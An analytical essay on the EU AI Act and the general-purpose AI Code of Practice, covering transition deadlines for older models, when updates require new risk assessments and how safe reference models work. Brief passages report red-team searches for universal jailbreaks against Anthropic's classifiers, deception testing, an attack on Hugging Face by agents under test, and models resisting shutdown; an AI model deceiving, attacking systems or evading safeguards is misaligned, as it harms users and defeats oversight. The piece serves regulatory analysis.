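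The declaration does not establish that GPT-5.2 is a new model. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were separate products of one pre-training run, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not made one by modifying the other, but the Commission would still count them as one model. The date in the filing is better evidence. OpenAI says it placed GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time, so these dates imply that neither model was available before, under any name. OpenAI evidently treats these point releases as new models and does not claim the extra time for them.

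None of this settles the status of GPT-5. In the GPT-5.2 summary, OpenAI mentions GPT-5 only as a source of synthetic training data, alongside its o-series and GPT-4 models. Training a model on another model's output does not place the two in one lifecycle, at least if the new model has its own large pre-training run. The filings do not identify the pre-training run that produced GPT-5.

Lists of published summaries do not resolve the question either. *GPAI Training Transparency*, maintained by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 summaries the lab has found and 46 more models that, in its preliminary view, need one. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 appear on neither list. The lab may consider them exempt, or may not have reviewed them yet.

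Anthropic's missing summaries are more suggestive. AIAL found summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models but none for Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6. Opus 4.1 came out in the same week as GPT-5, and Anthropic had been selling Opus 4 since May 2025. If all the Opus models up to 4.6 came from Opus 4's pre-training run, none of them needs a summary before August 2027. But Anthropic may instead have started publishing summaries when fines became likely. OpenAI's timing fits that explanation. Its summary for GPT-5.2 is marked as the first version and dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before the Commission could issue fines.

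If GPT-5 qualifies for the later deadline, OpenAI may never have to bring it into compliance. *GPT-5*, a page on a personal website that tracks AI products, reports that OpenAI will withdraw the model from its developer interface on 11 December 2026, almost eight months before the deadline. Developers will have had access to it for 16 months by then, whereas a two-year transition suits products that stay on the market for a decade.

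### How the Commission's reading fits the Act

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to older high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the cut-off date. Article 111(3), which covers general-purpose models, has no such clause.

This gives providers a strong argument. The legislators knew how to write a rule under which an update ends the special treatment of an older product, but they did not write one for models. They had a recent chance to add one in the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the text before and after those amendments, which replaced the fixed cut-off of 2 August 2026 in paragraph 2 with the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives that date as 2 December 2027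 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. The amendments also added a paragraph 4, which gives providers of generative AI systems already on the market a short transition period for marking AI-generated content. The legislators did not change paragraph 3, a year after the Commission had published its broad reading of it.

But the two paragraphs have different purposes. Article 111(2) exempts most older high-risk systems indefinitely, so without the clause on design changes a company could keep updating such a system without ever coming under the Act. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Article 111(3) only postpones the duties, which apply from August 2027 whether or not the model changes. The legislators had much less need for a change clause there, so its absence is little evidence of what they thought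 about updates, and it doesn't establish whether Heron 4.5 is the same model as Heron 4.

If anything, the wording of Article 111(2) supports the Commission on that last question. It refers to "those systems" undergoing significant changes in their designs, which implies that a system stays the same system after a redesign. By analogy, a model could change a great deal and still be the same model. But the legislators chose to end the exemption for a redesigned system, so they did not think that being the same product was enough to justify keeping the exemption.

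The concept of placing on the market comes from EU product law, which the Commission explains in a general handbook called the Blue Guide. Clifford Chance advises reading the Guidelines' examples in light of that handbook. The Blue Guide applies the concept to each individual product, not to a product type. If a manufacturer designed a washing machine before a new safety rule took effect, any unit first sold afterwards must still comply, unless the rule provides otherwise. One could similarly argue that Heron's maker placed Heron 4.5 on the market in March 2026, when these weights first reached a customer, and that the Act therefore applies to the model at once.

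The analogy fails because software has no obvious equivalent of the individual machine. If every download counted, Heron 4 itself would be placed on the market again whenever a new customer downloaded it, and Article 111(3) would protect little beyond the copies already delivered. The Commission seems to avoid this by treating a model as placed on the market only once. The examples in its Guidelines include a model's first availability through an online interface and its first upload to a public catalogue.

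Another idea in the Blue Guide applies better to models. A product may count as new if someone has changed it substantially to alter its original performance, purpose or type. There is a good argument that training that turned a chatbot into an agent able to work on a computer for hours would meet that test, even if it used only 2% of the original compute. The test is close to the sentence in recital 97 about fine-tuning a model into a new one, but it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 23.

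The purpose of the transition is the best argument against the providers. Companies with models already on sale had trained them before the duties began, and may not have kept the records that the Act now requires. The European Commission gives reasons of this kind in paragraphs 110 and 111. Those reasons don't apply to training in 2026, when the company knew the rules and could keep the required records. EU courts also tend to interpret exceptions narrowly. The broad reading favours established companies, since a rival that enters the market in 2026 with an equally capable model has to comply at once. In paragraph 113, the Commission promises "particular consideration" to providers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, but it doesn't give them a later deadline.

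The providers still have the better case on the wording. "Placed on the market before 2 August 2025" describes an event that happens to a model once, and the Commission has said publicly that later development does not produce another model. Fining a company that had relied on this statement would be awkward for the Commission. The Court of Justice is not constrained by the statement. It could leave Article 111(3) as it is and hold, in line with recital 97, that a sufficiently changed version is a new model. That would bring Heron 4.5 under the Act at once, but it would also undo the one-model rule for every other purpose. It would be less disruptive for the Commission to amend paragraph 109 so that the extra time covers only versions on the market before the cut-off.

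### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code does not change the 2027 deadline. The Code is a way to show compliance with duties under the Act, and the Commission says in paragraph 98 that a signatory's commitments become relevant to compliance only once those duties apply. It was referring to August 2025, but the same reasoning suggests August 2027 for an older model. So if Heron's maker had signed the Code but written no Model Report for Heron 4.5, that alone would not break the Act in 2026. The one-year promise to treat signatories as acting in good faith mattered mainly for newer models, for which the duties already applied.

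Signing the Code may affect how closely the Commission checks a claim to the later deadline. Such a claim depends on which pre-training run a product came from and when the first product of that run reached the EU. The template for training summaries covers both earlier models and the date of market entry, but a provider that relies on the extra time need not publish a summary until 2027. The Commission therefore has to ask providers for this information, and non-signatories can expect more such questions than signatories. If a signatory applies the Code to an older model early, the Commission might also count this in its favour when setting any later fine.

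An older model can also matter under the Code well before 2027, because a signatory may be able to use it as the safe reference model for a newer one.

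## When the Code of Practice requires a new assessment of an updated version

Under the Guidelines, Heron 5.5 is a later stage of Heron 5, not a new model. If Heron's maker has signed the Code, it may still have to assess Heron 5.5 before selling it. That depends on whether the update undermines the company's reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

### What the Code means by "model"

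*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) acknowledges that one model can have many versions, which may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. The glossary of its safety and security chapter gives "model" a meaning that varies with the context.

By default, "model" in the Code means the relevant version or versions, "as the context requires". For example, a signatory must put the model's system prompt in its Model Report, and Heron 5 has one system prompt as a chatbot and a different one when it has a command line. But signatories have to work out for themselves which versions a duty covers, and they may prefer the answer that means less work.

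In risk assessment and mitigation, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Heron's maker therefore can't test only the finished chatbot. Developers often keep an internal "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Testing it shows roughly what capabilities someone would have if they stole the model or got around its safeguards. A cheap, weaker version also matters if millions of people use it. The glossary's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself, so a version that never leaves the company can count too.

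When signatories have to compare models, "model" means a single version. If "Heron 5" covered five versions of different ability, nobody could say whether it was more capable than a rival. Under the Code, signatories must protect a model against theft unless it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. Heron's maker might have to protect Heron 5 but not Heron 5 Mini, even if the two otherwise count as one model. A comparison also determines whether a version gets relief as a similarly safe or safer model.

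The glossary contains no test for when a changed version becomes a different model. The Code tells signatories to read the chapter together with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. That guidance includes the Guidelines, which came out eight days after the Code and supply the rule. If a provider places a model on the market only once, the full risk assessment that the Code requires before market entry is due once for each large pre-training run. For every later version, the duty to reassess comes from the rules on keeping the Model Report up to date.

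### Lighter evaluations at trigger points

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's safety framework must set out the trigger points for running lighter evaluations of a model. The suggested criteria in Measure 1.2 are time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute (the compute a model uses to produce its answers) and affordances (what its set-up lets it do, for instance through tools). Heron's maker could run these evaluations every three months, after every 5 × 10^23 FLOP of added training, and before adding each new tool.

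The company has to justify these choices, but the Code sets no maximum interval between tests. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days after the company approves it, so the Office can at least see a gap and ask about it.

A lighter evaluation may be a batch of automated tests that runs overnight, but the evaluations in a full assessment must meet much higher standards. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do with the tools it will have in practice. They need adequate time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must normally take part.

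The lighter tests, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents are meant to show when a full assessment is necessary. Poorly designed tests can miss important changes. For example, if Heron's maker gives Heron 5 a command line and then reruns a set of written questions about hacking, the score may not change, because the questions don't involve using a command line.

### The full assessment and the list of versions

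In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. Under Measure 1.2, it must do this at least before placing the model on the market and whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report.

A developer need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. When Heron's developer trains Heron 5.5 on programming tasks, it must test the model's hacking skills again, but it may want to carry over its results on biological weapons from Heron 5. That could be legitimate, but training on programming may improve a model's reasoning in other fields, so a few inexpensive biology tests would be a sensible check before relying on the old results.

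Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to cover the versions already on the market or in use and those the signatory is going to release, and to describe how their risks and safeguards differ. The signatory must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office can compare that plan with what the signatory later releases.

Measure 7.1 also requires a specification of how the signatory intends the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* discusses this requirement and names OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution as examples. The specification includes the system prompt, which developers can change within hours.

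A new version or a new system prompt does not by itself oblige the signatory to update the report, so the list of versions can go out of date. The transparency chapter partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to update their general documentation to reflect relevant changes, including "updated versions of the same model" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs). They must keep the older documentation until ten years after the model enters the market. But the AI Office sees any of this documentation only if it asks.

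### When an update triggers a new report

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". The measure's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) or affordances, whether through post-training, more tools or more inference compute. They also include a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents, near misses, and new research that casts doubt on the earlier tests. These grounds cover updates that a compute threshold would miss, such as Heron 5's command line or the training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1.

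The signatory must set some of the conditions for an update itself, by stating in the Model Report which foreseeable developments would invalidate its justification. For example, Heron's maker might write that it considers the risk of cyberattacks acceptable as long as Heron 5 can't complete an attack without human help. A specific condition like this makes the later decision much easier to check than a vague promise to watch for important changes.

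But the glossary doesn't define "materially", and signatories can disagree in good faith about what it means. Suppose Heron's maker considers a score of 60% on a hacking test dangerous, keeps a safety margin of 10 points and so accepts any score below 50%. Heron 5 scored 35% in February and scores 48% with the command line. The company could argue that its justification still holds, because a safety margin under the Code is supposed to allow for improvements after the assessment.

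There are two good replies. First, the Code of Practice lists a material change in capabilities as a ground for an update without requiring that the change use up the safety margin. Second, the 48% comes from a lighter test, which may have missed some of the model's capabilities, so the company needs the full assessment to know whether the model is really below 50%. The second reply seems decisive this close to the limit. With a score of 38%, the company would have a much better case for not updating.

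The wording also matters when small changes add up. If four minor updates each add three percentage points, no single one looks material, but together they take Heron 5 from 35% to 47%. The signatory has to ask whether the justification it wrote for the model at 35% still holds, so it should compare each version with the one it last reported on rather than the previous one. This protects against gradual drift only if the signatory runs the tests that would reveal it.

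More guidance could settle some of this. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say the AI Office should keep supplementing the Code with advice on how to comply as the technology develops. A few worked examples of material and immaterial updates would be a good start.

### Deliberate changes and other grounds

When a signatory's own change triggers the update, the signatory must finish both the full assessment and the updated report before putting that change on the market. For other triggers, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. The difference makes sense because a company controls when it launches a change, but not when outside researchers discover that its model is better at hacking than it thought.

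However, the strict deadline applies only if the change requires a report update, and the signatory decides whether it does before completing the full assessment. A company that wrongly judges a change immaterial can therefore release it straight away. If monitoring later shows a large effect, the company must update the report, but customers will already have had the new version. The AI Office could argue that the company had reasonable grounds to know before the launch that the change was material. To settle that, it would want to see the lighter evaluations and the reasoning behind the decision. Signatories must keep records of key decisions in their risk assessment and produce them on request.

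The strict deadline also doesn't cover deliberate changes that stay inside the company. If Heron's maker gives its own researchers a much stronger Heron 5 months before customers get it, it has a reasonable amount of time to update the report. The Code still bars it from going ahead with development or internal use unless it has found the risk acceptable. But a fixed date might be most useful for internal versions like this one, because the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a test.

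### The six-monthly report and the filing deadlines

Signatories must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. This too requires a full assessment, although it may reuse earlier results. A fixed interval can waste testers' time when little has changed, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is material, and it limits how long an update wrongly judged immaterial can go unreported.

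A signatory can skip the report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

The exception for unchanged models does not contain the word "materially", so, read literally, even a small change that needed no report of its own makes the six-monthly report due. Loosening the filters around a model should also make it due, because looser filters can increase risk more than a little extra training does. But a signatory could claim that the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged, and so skip the report. An appendix on sources of risk lists weak guardrails under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", which leaves open whether they count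 as an affordance. In any case, if the loosening undermines the justification for accepting the risk, the signatory must assess the change before release.

It is also unclear whether a point release can be the "more capable model" that excuses a signatory. Heron 5.5 is more capable than Heron 5 if one compares single versions, as the glossary requires. But under the Guidelines, releasing it doesn't count as placing another model on the market. The Code also doesn't explain what happens if the promised launch is delayed.

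Under Measure 7.7, a company must give the AI Office access to the first Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and to an updated report within five business days of the report being "confirmed", meaning approved under the company's own procedures. The company can therefore approve an updated report and release the new version the same day, and the AI Office may not see the report until a week later. The measure does not require the AI Office's approval for release.

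A signatory may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the justification for accepting the risk and any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but need not include the detailed test results. The Code allows this delay "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", so a company that wants it for an update to an existing model may have to argue for it, even though the same sentence mentions updates.

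Several models can share one report if the assessment and safeguards of one "cannot be understood without reference to the other model(s)". Selling two models under one family name is not enough. A single report would make sense if, for example, Heron's maker trained a small model from scratch only to check Heron 5's answers for dangerous content, and this checker was itself a systemic-risk model.

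### A timeline for Heron 5

In the following timeline, Heron's maker has signed the Code, and Heron 5 is one of its most capable models. The dates are not adjusted for public holidays.

| Date | Event | What is due | What the company judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | Heron 5 goes on sale | Full assessment and Model Report | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| 14 April 2026 | Minor tune for shorter answers | Updated general documentation | Whether the change is immaterial |
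| 15 June 2026 | Heron 5 gets a command line | Full assessment and updated report before launch; AI Office access by 19 June | Whether the change is material |
| 30 September 2026 | Heron 5.5 goes on sale after heavy reinforcement learning | Full assessment and updated report before launch; AI Office access by 6 October | Which earlier results still hold |
| 3 November 2026 | The company learns of Heron 5.5's role in a serious cyberattack | Incident report by 8 November; updated Model Report within a reasonable time | How long is reasonable |
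| 6 April 2027 | Six months since the report on Heron 5.5 | Updated report, if none has followed the incident | Whether an exception applies |

The company must approve its safety framework by 27 January, two weeks before the first sale, or within four weeks of notifying the Commission, whichever is earlier. For the April tune, it runs its automated tests, finds no difference and leaves the Model Report unchanged. That decision is reasonable in April, though someone may question it if the shorter answers are later found to contain fewer warnings.

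The June launch takes more planning. Testing lasts 20 business days, from 11 May to 5 June, and the company approves the updated report on Friday 12 June. Customers get the command line on Monday 15 June. The company doesn't have to give the AI Office the report until Friday 19 June, and if the extra 15 business days are available and start only then, the Office might have to wait until 10 July for the details.

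If the company instead decides that the command line is not a material change, no assessment is due before the launch. The next fixed date is 10 August, six months after the first report, and by then customers will have been using the tool for eight weeks. If Heron 5.5 were due on 7 September, less than a month after that date, the company might try to skip the August report as well, and the wait would grow to 12 weeks.

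Heron 5.5's reinforcement learning ends on 18 September and its release is on 30 September, which is too short a gap for 20 business days of testing. The company can start testing saved checkpoints from the training run on 31 August and repeat the most important tests on the final weights. The rule against needless duplication seems to allow this, provided the last part of the training didn't change the model much. If the model improved sharply in the final week, the company should postpone the release.

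The company must report the November incident, a serious cybersecurity breach, within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must then send the AI Office further information at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The updated risk assessment has no such deadline, even though the incident may have shown that the September assessment was wrong.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

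On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as "the same underlying model". Fable 5 is available to everyone. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is available to a small group of companies that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure, and Anthropic has lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them.

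Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reports that the two share one model, presumably based on Anthropic's word. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* reports that Anthropic describes the safeguards as a layer separate from the weights, which it applies while the model is running.

If this is right, the two products are one model under both the Guidelines and the Code, and different safeguards are one of the glossary's examples of what separates versions. Both belong in the risk assessment, Fable 5 because it is available to the general public and Mythos 5 because it is one of the most advanced versions and has some of its safeguards removed. Anthropic couldn't meet the Code by assessing Fable 5 alone, even if it offered Mythos 5 only in the United States, because the glossary does not limit the relevant versions to those on the EU market. One Model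 Report can cover both, with a description of how their safeguards and risks differ.

Anthropic's published testing mostly fits this approach. It measured misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model is the same. The inference is fair for tendencies that come from the weights. For cyberattacks the classifiers matter, so Anthropic tested Fable 5 separately and found that the classifiers stopped it from making any progress on the attack tasks, though these tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards. In other tests, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on any request, and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

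The changes Anthropic planned for after the launch are harder to classify. It intends to give some biologists Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Under the Code, this is a third version. The first Model Report must cover future versions, and Anthropic announced this plan on launch day, so it could have described and assessed the biologists' version there. If it did, the later release may not require an update to the report. If the report justified the biological risk on the basis of the classifiers, removing them undermines that justification, and Anthropic must complete a new full assessment before the release.

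Anthropic also wants to offer Mythos 5 to more organisations. The version itself would not change, but its use could change materially, and the Code of Practice counts release strategies and the number of users among the sources of risk. An expansion from a few dozen partners to thousands would very likely require an updated report. It is less clear when the update would be due, because only a "deliberate change to a model" has to wait for the assessment, and adding customers, though deliberate, may not be a change to the model. Assessing first is still sensible, because a company can hardly undo what thousands of new users have already done with the model.

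When Fable 5 hands a request about computer viruses to its fallback model, Opus 4.8, the danger depends on what Opus 4.8 will answer. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger model, Fable 5 would become riskier without any change to its own weights or classifiers. Fully understanding Fable 5's safeguards therefore requires knowing how capable Opus 4.8 is, which gives Anthropic a good case for covering both models in one Model Report, even if they come from separate pre-training runs.

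## Using an earlier model's assessment for a later one: safe reference models

The Code also lets a signatory assess a model by comparing it with another whose risk the signatory has already accepted. Suppose Heron's maker trains a new model from scratch and can show that it is no more dangerous than Heron 5, whose risk the company has already accepted. The new model then counts as a "similarly safe or safer model", with Heron 5 as its "safe reference model", and the company can skip some of the Code's duties. Samwald and colleagues list the conditions in Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter.

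Safe reference models matter most when the two models come from different pre-training runs. A signatory can already reuse the still-valid parts of a model's own earlier assessments, but a model from a new run has no earlier assessments. Because the glossary's comparisons are between single versions, a signatory can probably also use Heron 5 as the reference for Heron 5.5.

### Which models can serve as a reference

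Under Appendix 2.1, a model may be a safe reference model for a particular systemic risk, such as cyberattacks, if three things are true:

- It went on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with the finding that its risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The signatory has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards.
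- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

An older model therefore needs no assessment to serve as a reference. Heron 4, on sale since March 2025, qualifies even without a Model Report, and it may well not have one, because its maker has until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The drafters had little choice if they wanted the relief to work from the start, since no model had a Model Report when the Code came out. Some months of use without a disaster are also evidence of safety, though weak evidence for risks like biological weapons, where one success in many thousands of attempts would be a catastrophe.

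The cut-off is three weeks earlier than the Act's, so a model that entered the EU market on 20 July 2025 has until 2027 to comply but can't be a safe reference model without a full assessment. Under the Guidelines, Heron 4.5, the 2026 update of Heron 4, is the same model as Heron 4, so the company might claim that Heron 4.5 was also on the market before July 2025. The glossary seems to rule out this claim, because the version in the comparison dates from 2026.

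Under the Code, a signatory is assumed to have sufficient visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Published weights alone may not be enough. For example, a start-up that trains another company's downloadable model so heavily that it becomes a provider itself has the weights but may lack details of the original training data. It would then have to argue that it knows enough about the model and allow a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know. If the original model was released after 10 July 2025, the start-up also depends on the original provider having sent the AI Office a Model Report.

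### How similar the new model has to be

Appendix 2.2 first requires that, after identifying the new model's risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the risk in question. Suppose Heron's maker trains Heron 5 Medium, a model with its own pre-training run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It is weaker than Heron 5 but costs a tenth as much to run, so a propagandist could afford to have it hold a million personalised conversations. The Code lists scalability among the sources of systemic risk, so the company should consider, before looking at any test scores, whether the lower cost creates a new scenario.

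The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on any relevant light-weight benchmark that is at least state of the art. The signatory must run these benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which also governs its other evaluations. It may disregard minor gains in capability if they do not materially increase the risk.

The new model must also have no known differences from the reference model, for example in its architecture, propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

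How much a "negligible margin of error" allows depends on the test. If a benchmark has 400 questions and Heron 5 answers 60% of them correctly, the standard error of that score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

The difference between two such scores has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. A signatory might therefore argue that a new model scoring 65% is within the margin of error. Accepting that argument would favour small tests, because their margins are wider and larger gains would fall within them. Reliably distinguishing 61% from 60% would take about 18,000 questions, or fewer if both models answer the same ones.

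The better reading is that 7 points is not negligible. The Code also tells signatories to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", so uncertainty should count against the new model. If a signatory can't rule out a material gain, it should run a larger test or do without the relief.

Even a precise benchmark score is limited evidence of how dangerous a model is, and two models with equal scores may not be equally dangerous. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests benchmarks such as Cybench for hacking and WMDP for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, but warns that there is no clear mapping from such scores to the capacity for real-world harm.

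The signatory's choice of reference version also affects the result. Heron 5 scored 35% on a hacking test as a chatbot without tools and 48% with a command line. If the signatory uses the command-line version as its reference, a new model that scores 45% without tools passes the benchmark test, although it is much better at hacking than Heron 5 when both have the same tools. Adding a command line later would be a deliberate change and would reopen the question of whether Heron 5's assessment can be used for the new model. Comparing the two models with the same tools from the start would be better.

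### What the status excuses

The signatory judges similarity separately for each risk, and some of the relief is separate too:

| Duty | Relief for a similarly safe or safer model | Which risks must qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation in the full assessment | Not required | The risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required | The risk in question |
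| Model Report update every six months | Not required | Every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Not required | Not stated, presumably every risk |
| Published summary of the safety framework | Not required if all the signatory's models qualify | Not stated, presumably every risk |

If Heron 5 Medium is similarly safe for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for manipulation, outside evaluators need to test it only for manipulation. The company must still update the Model Report every six months if the model is among its most capable. A company with a frontier model will rarely get the relief for its framework, because its best model usually has no equally capable earlier model to serve as a reference.

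The exemption from external evaluation is probably the most valuable part of the relief. Without it, a signatory can skip external evaluation only if it has searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The signatory must still meet every other requirement, from doing its own risk analysis to reporting incidents. It must also justify, in the new model's Model Report, why the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions.

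It is less clear how much internal testing the signatory can drop. METR (2025) revised its template in August for the final Code, and that version has the company run lighter evaluations on a similarly safe model to confirm that it stays within established bounds. The Code doesn't say that a company can do this. Its written exemptions cover outside evaluators, updates to the AI Office and publication, but not the signatory's own evaluations. There are two arguments for METR's version. A recital asks for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and Appendix 2 mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that a signatory may do some parts less thoroughly. But METR says in the November 2025 edition that the template may not fully comply with the Code, so a signatory shouldn't treat it as permission to test less.

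Claiming the relief also has a drawback. The Code's definition of a "similar model" includes both safe reference models and similarly safe or safer ones, and the Code gives a serious incident involving a similar model as an example of grounds for updating a Model Report. If Heron 5 causes a serious incident, the company will find it hard to argue that the incident has no bearing on Heron 5 Medium, because it has told the AI Office that the two are alike.

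### A family released together

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains the clause's purpose with an example. Campos founded SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on AI risk. In his example, a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models) at the same time and releases all three. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very few specific things left to do for Sonnet and Haiku, and most of the effort goes into Opus.

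This is a sensible use of scarce testers. If outsiders spend a month trying to get help with a biological weapon from the strongest model and fail, another month on a weaker model with the same safeguards will probably teach them little. But "very few" overstates the relief unless one accepts METR's reading on internal tests. The smaller models still need their own Model Reports, or a shared one if they meet the Code's narrow conditions for it.

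Opus can serve as a reference only once the AI Office has received its Model Report, so the company has to submit that report before relying on Opus for Sonnet, even if all three models go on sale the same day. If the company uses the option to send an interim report for Opus and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, the AI Office could reasonably say that it hasn't yet received the Model Report. Sonnet would then need its own outside evaluators or would have to wait.

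The relief is also limited to certain families. Sizes from one pre-training run already count as one model, and a small model with its own run may have no systemic-risk duties at all. The clause therefore matters mostly for mid-sized models like Heron 5 Medium, which have a separate run above the threshold. It helps much less with the next generation, because a new mid-sized model that outperforms last year's largest fails the comparison and needs a full assessment.

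### From descent to resemblance

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues initially used a different concept, asking signatories to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risk. Commitment II.11 required signatories to obtain independent external assessments before release unless they could deem the model "sufficiently safe".

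The counterpart of a safe originator model in this draft was a "safely derived model". METR based its first template on the draft and gave safely derived models as an example of a broader rule. Under this rule, a company that makes minor changes to a model it has already assessed may omit some or all of the process if the reasons for accepting the original's risk clearly apply to the derivative. A quantised Heron 5 would be a natural candidate, but Heron 5 Medium would not, because the company trained it from scratch.

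In the final Code, a model's ancestry no longer matters by itself. Heron 5 Medium can qualify even though it shares no weights with Heron 5, while a direct descendant does not qualify if its scores are materially higher. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was a close descendant of V3 but much better at mathematics. If a similar gain showed up on a test of dangerous abilities, V3's assessment would be of little use in judging the new model.

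The lifecycle rule may help explain the change. Once the Commission had decided that a provider's own later development of a model never creates a new one, most of a company's derivatives counted as versions of the original model. A concept limited to derivatives would then have been useful mainly to other companies that modify a model. Models from separate pre-training runs are not derived from one another, so the drafters needed another basis for comparing them.

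Models that share weights tend to behave alike, even in ways nobody has thought to test. Two models from separate training runs, however, may have the same hacking score but behave quite differently when someone tries to shut them down. Light-weight benchmarks mostly measure ability, so the condition on "known differences" has to catch differences of this kind. But the less a signatory has studied its new model, the fewer differences it will know of. The required safety margin for uncertainty is supposed to correct for this, and the signatory's own evaluations should too, which is another reason not to make those evaluations lighter.

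### Ten small steps

Small differences add up if each new model becomes the reference for the next. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 60 on a test of dangerous biology knowledge, and the company allows a margin of 1.5 points between a new model and its reference. The company then trains ten successors, each scoring one point higher than the last. Every successor is within the margin, but the tenth scores 70, ten points above the model that was fully assessed.

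| Model | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor 1 | 61 | 1 | 1 |
| Successor 2 | 62 | 1 | 2 |
| Successor 5 | 65 | 1 | 5 |
| Successor 10 | 70 | 1 | 10 |

With the original model as a fixed reference, the first successor qualifies and the second does not. If the company replaces the reference at every step, all ten qualify, and the last one scores 70. At one release every two months, this takes less than two years. In general, with a margin of m, a qualifying model can score at most 60 + m if the reference is fixed, but up to 60 + n · m after n steps if it moves.

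A company can also replace its reference only with models that have been through the full process without relief. The first successor, at 61, qualifies for relief. The second, at 62, needs a full assessment with outside evaluators and can then serve as the reference for the third. This pattern repeats, so outside evaluators test five of the ten successors, compared with none in the chain where the reference changes at every step.

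The allowance for minor gains makes the problem worse because it can permit steps larger than the margin of error. A one-point gain in biology knowledge may well make no material difference to the risk. A total gain of ten points might, but nobody checks for that if each model is compared only with the one before it.

With such a chain, the company must still compare each successor with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it has set the limit at 65, its internal tests should keep it from releasing the fifth successor. But if those tests fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, no outside evaluator is there to notice.

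### Whether the Code allows the chain

A model from after July 2025 can serve as a reference only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". It is unclear whether a model meets this requirement if it skipped external evaluation because it counted as a similarly safe model.

The wording of Appendix 2 suggests that a model that relied on a reference to skip or reduce parts of the full process has not completed it. If the model loses its reference, the signatory may have to go back to "completing all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process. The Code also tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A chain of reference models that lets risk grow without any outside test works against that purpose.

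A company could reply that the exemption from external evaluation is part of the process, so a model that validly used it has completed everything required. It could argue that every model, including a similarly safe one, has to go through the full process before release, so if skipping external evaluation left the process incomplete, every signatory that used the exemption would break the Code by releasing the model. A signatory that searches for outside evaluators and finds none may also release its model without them, and it has presumably still completed the process.

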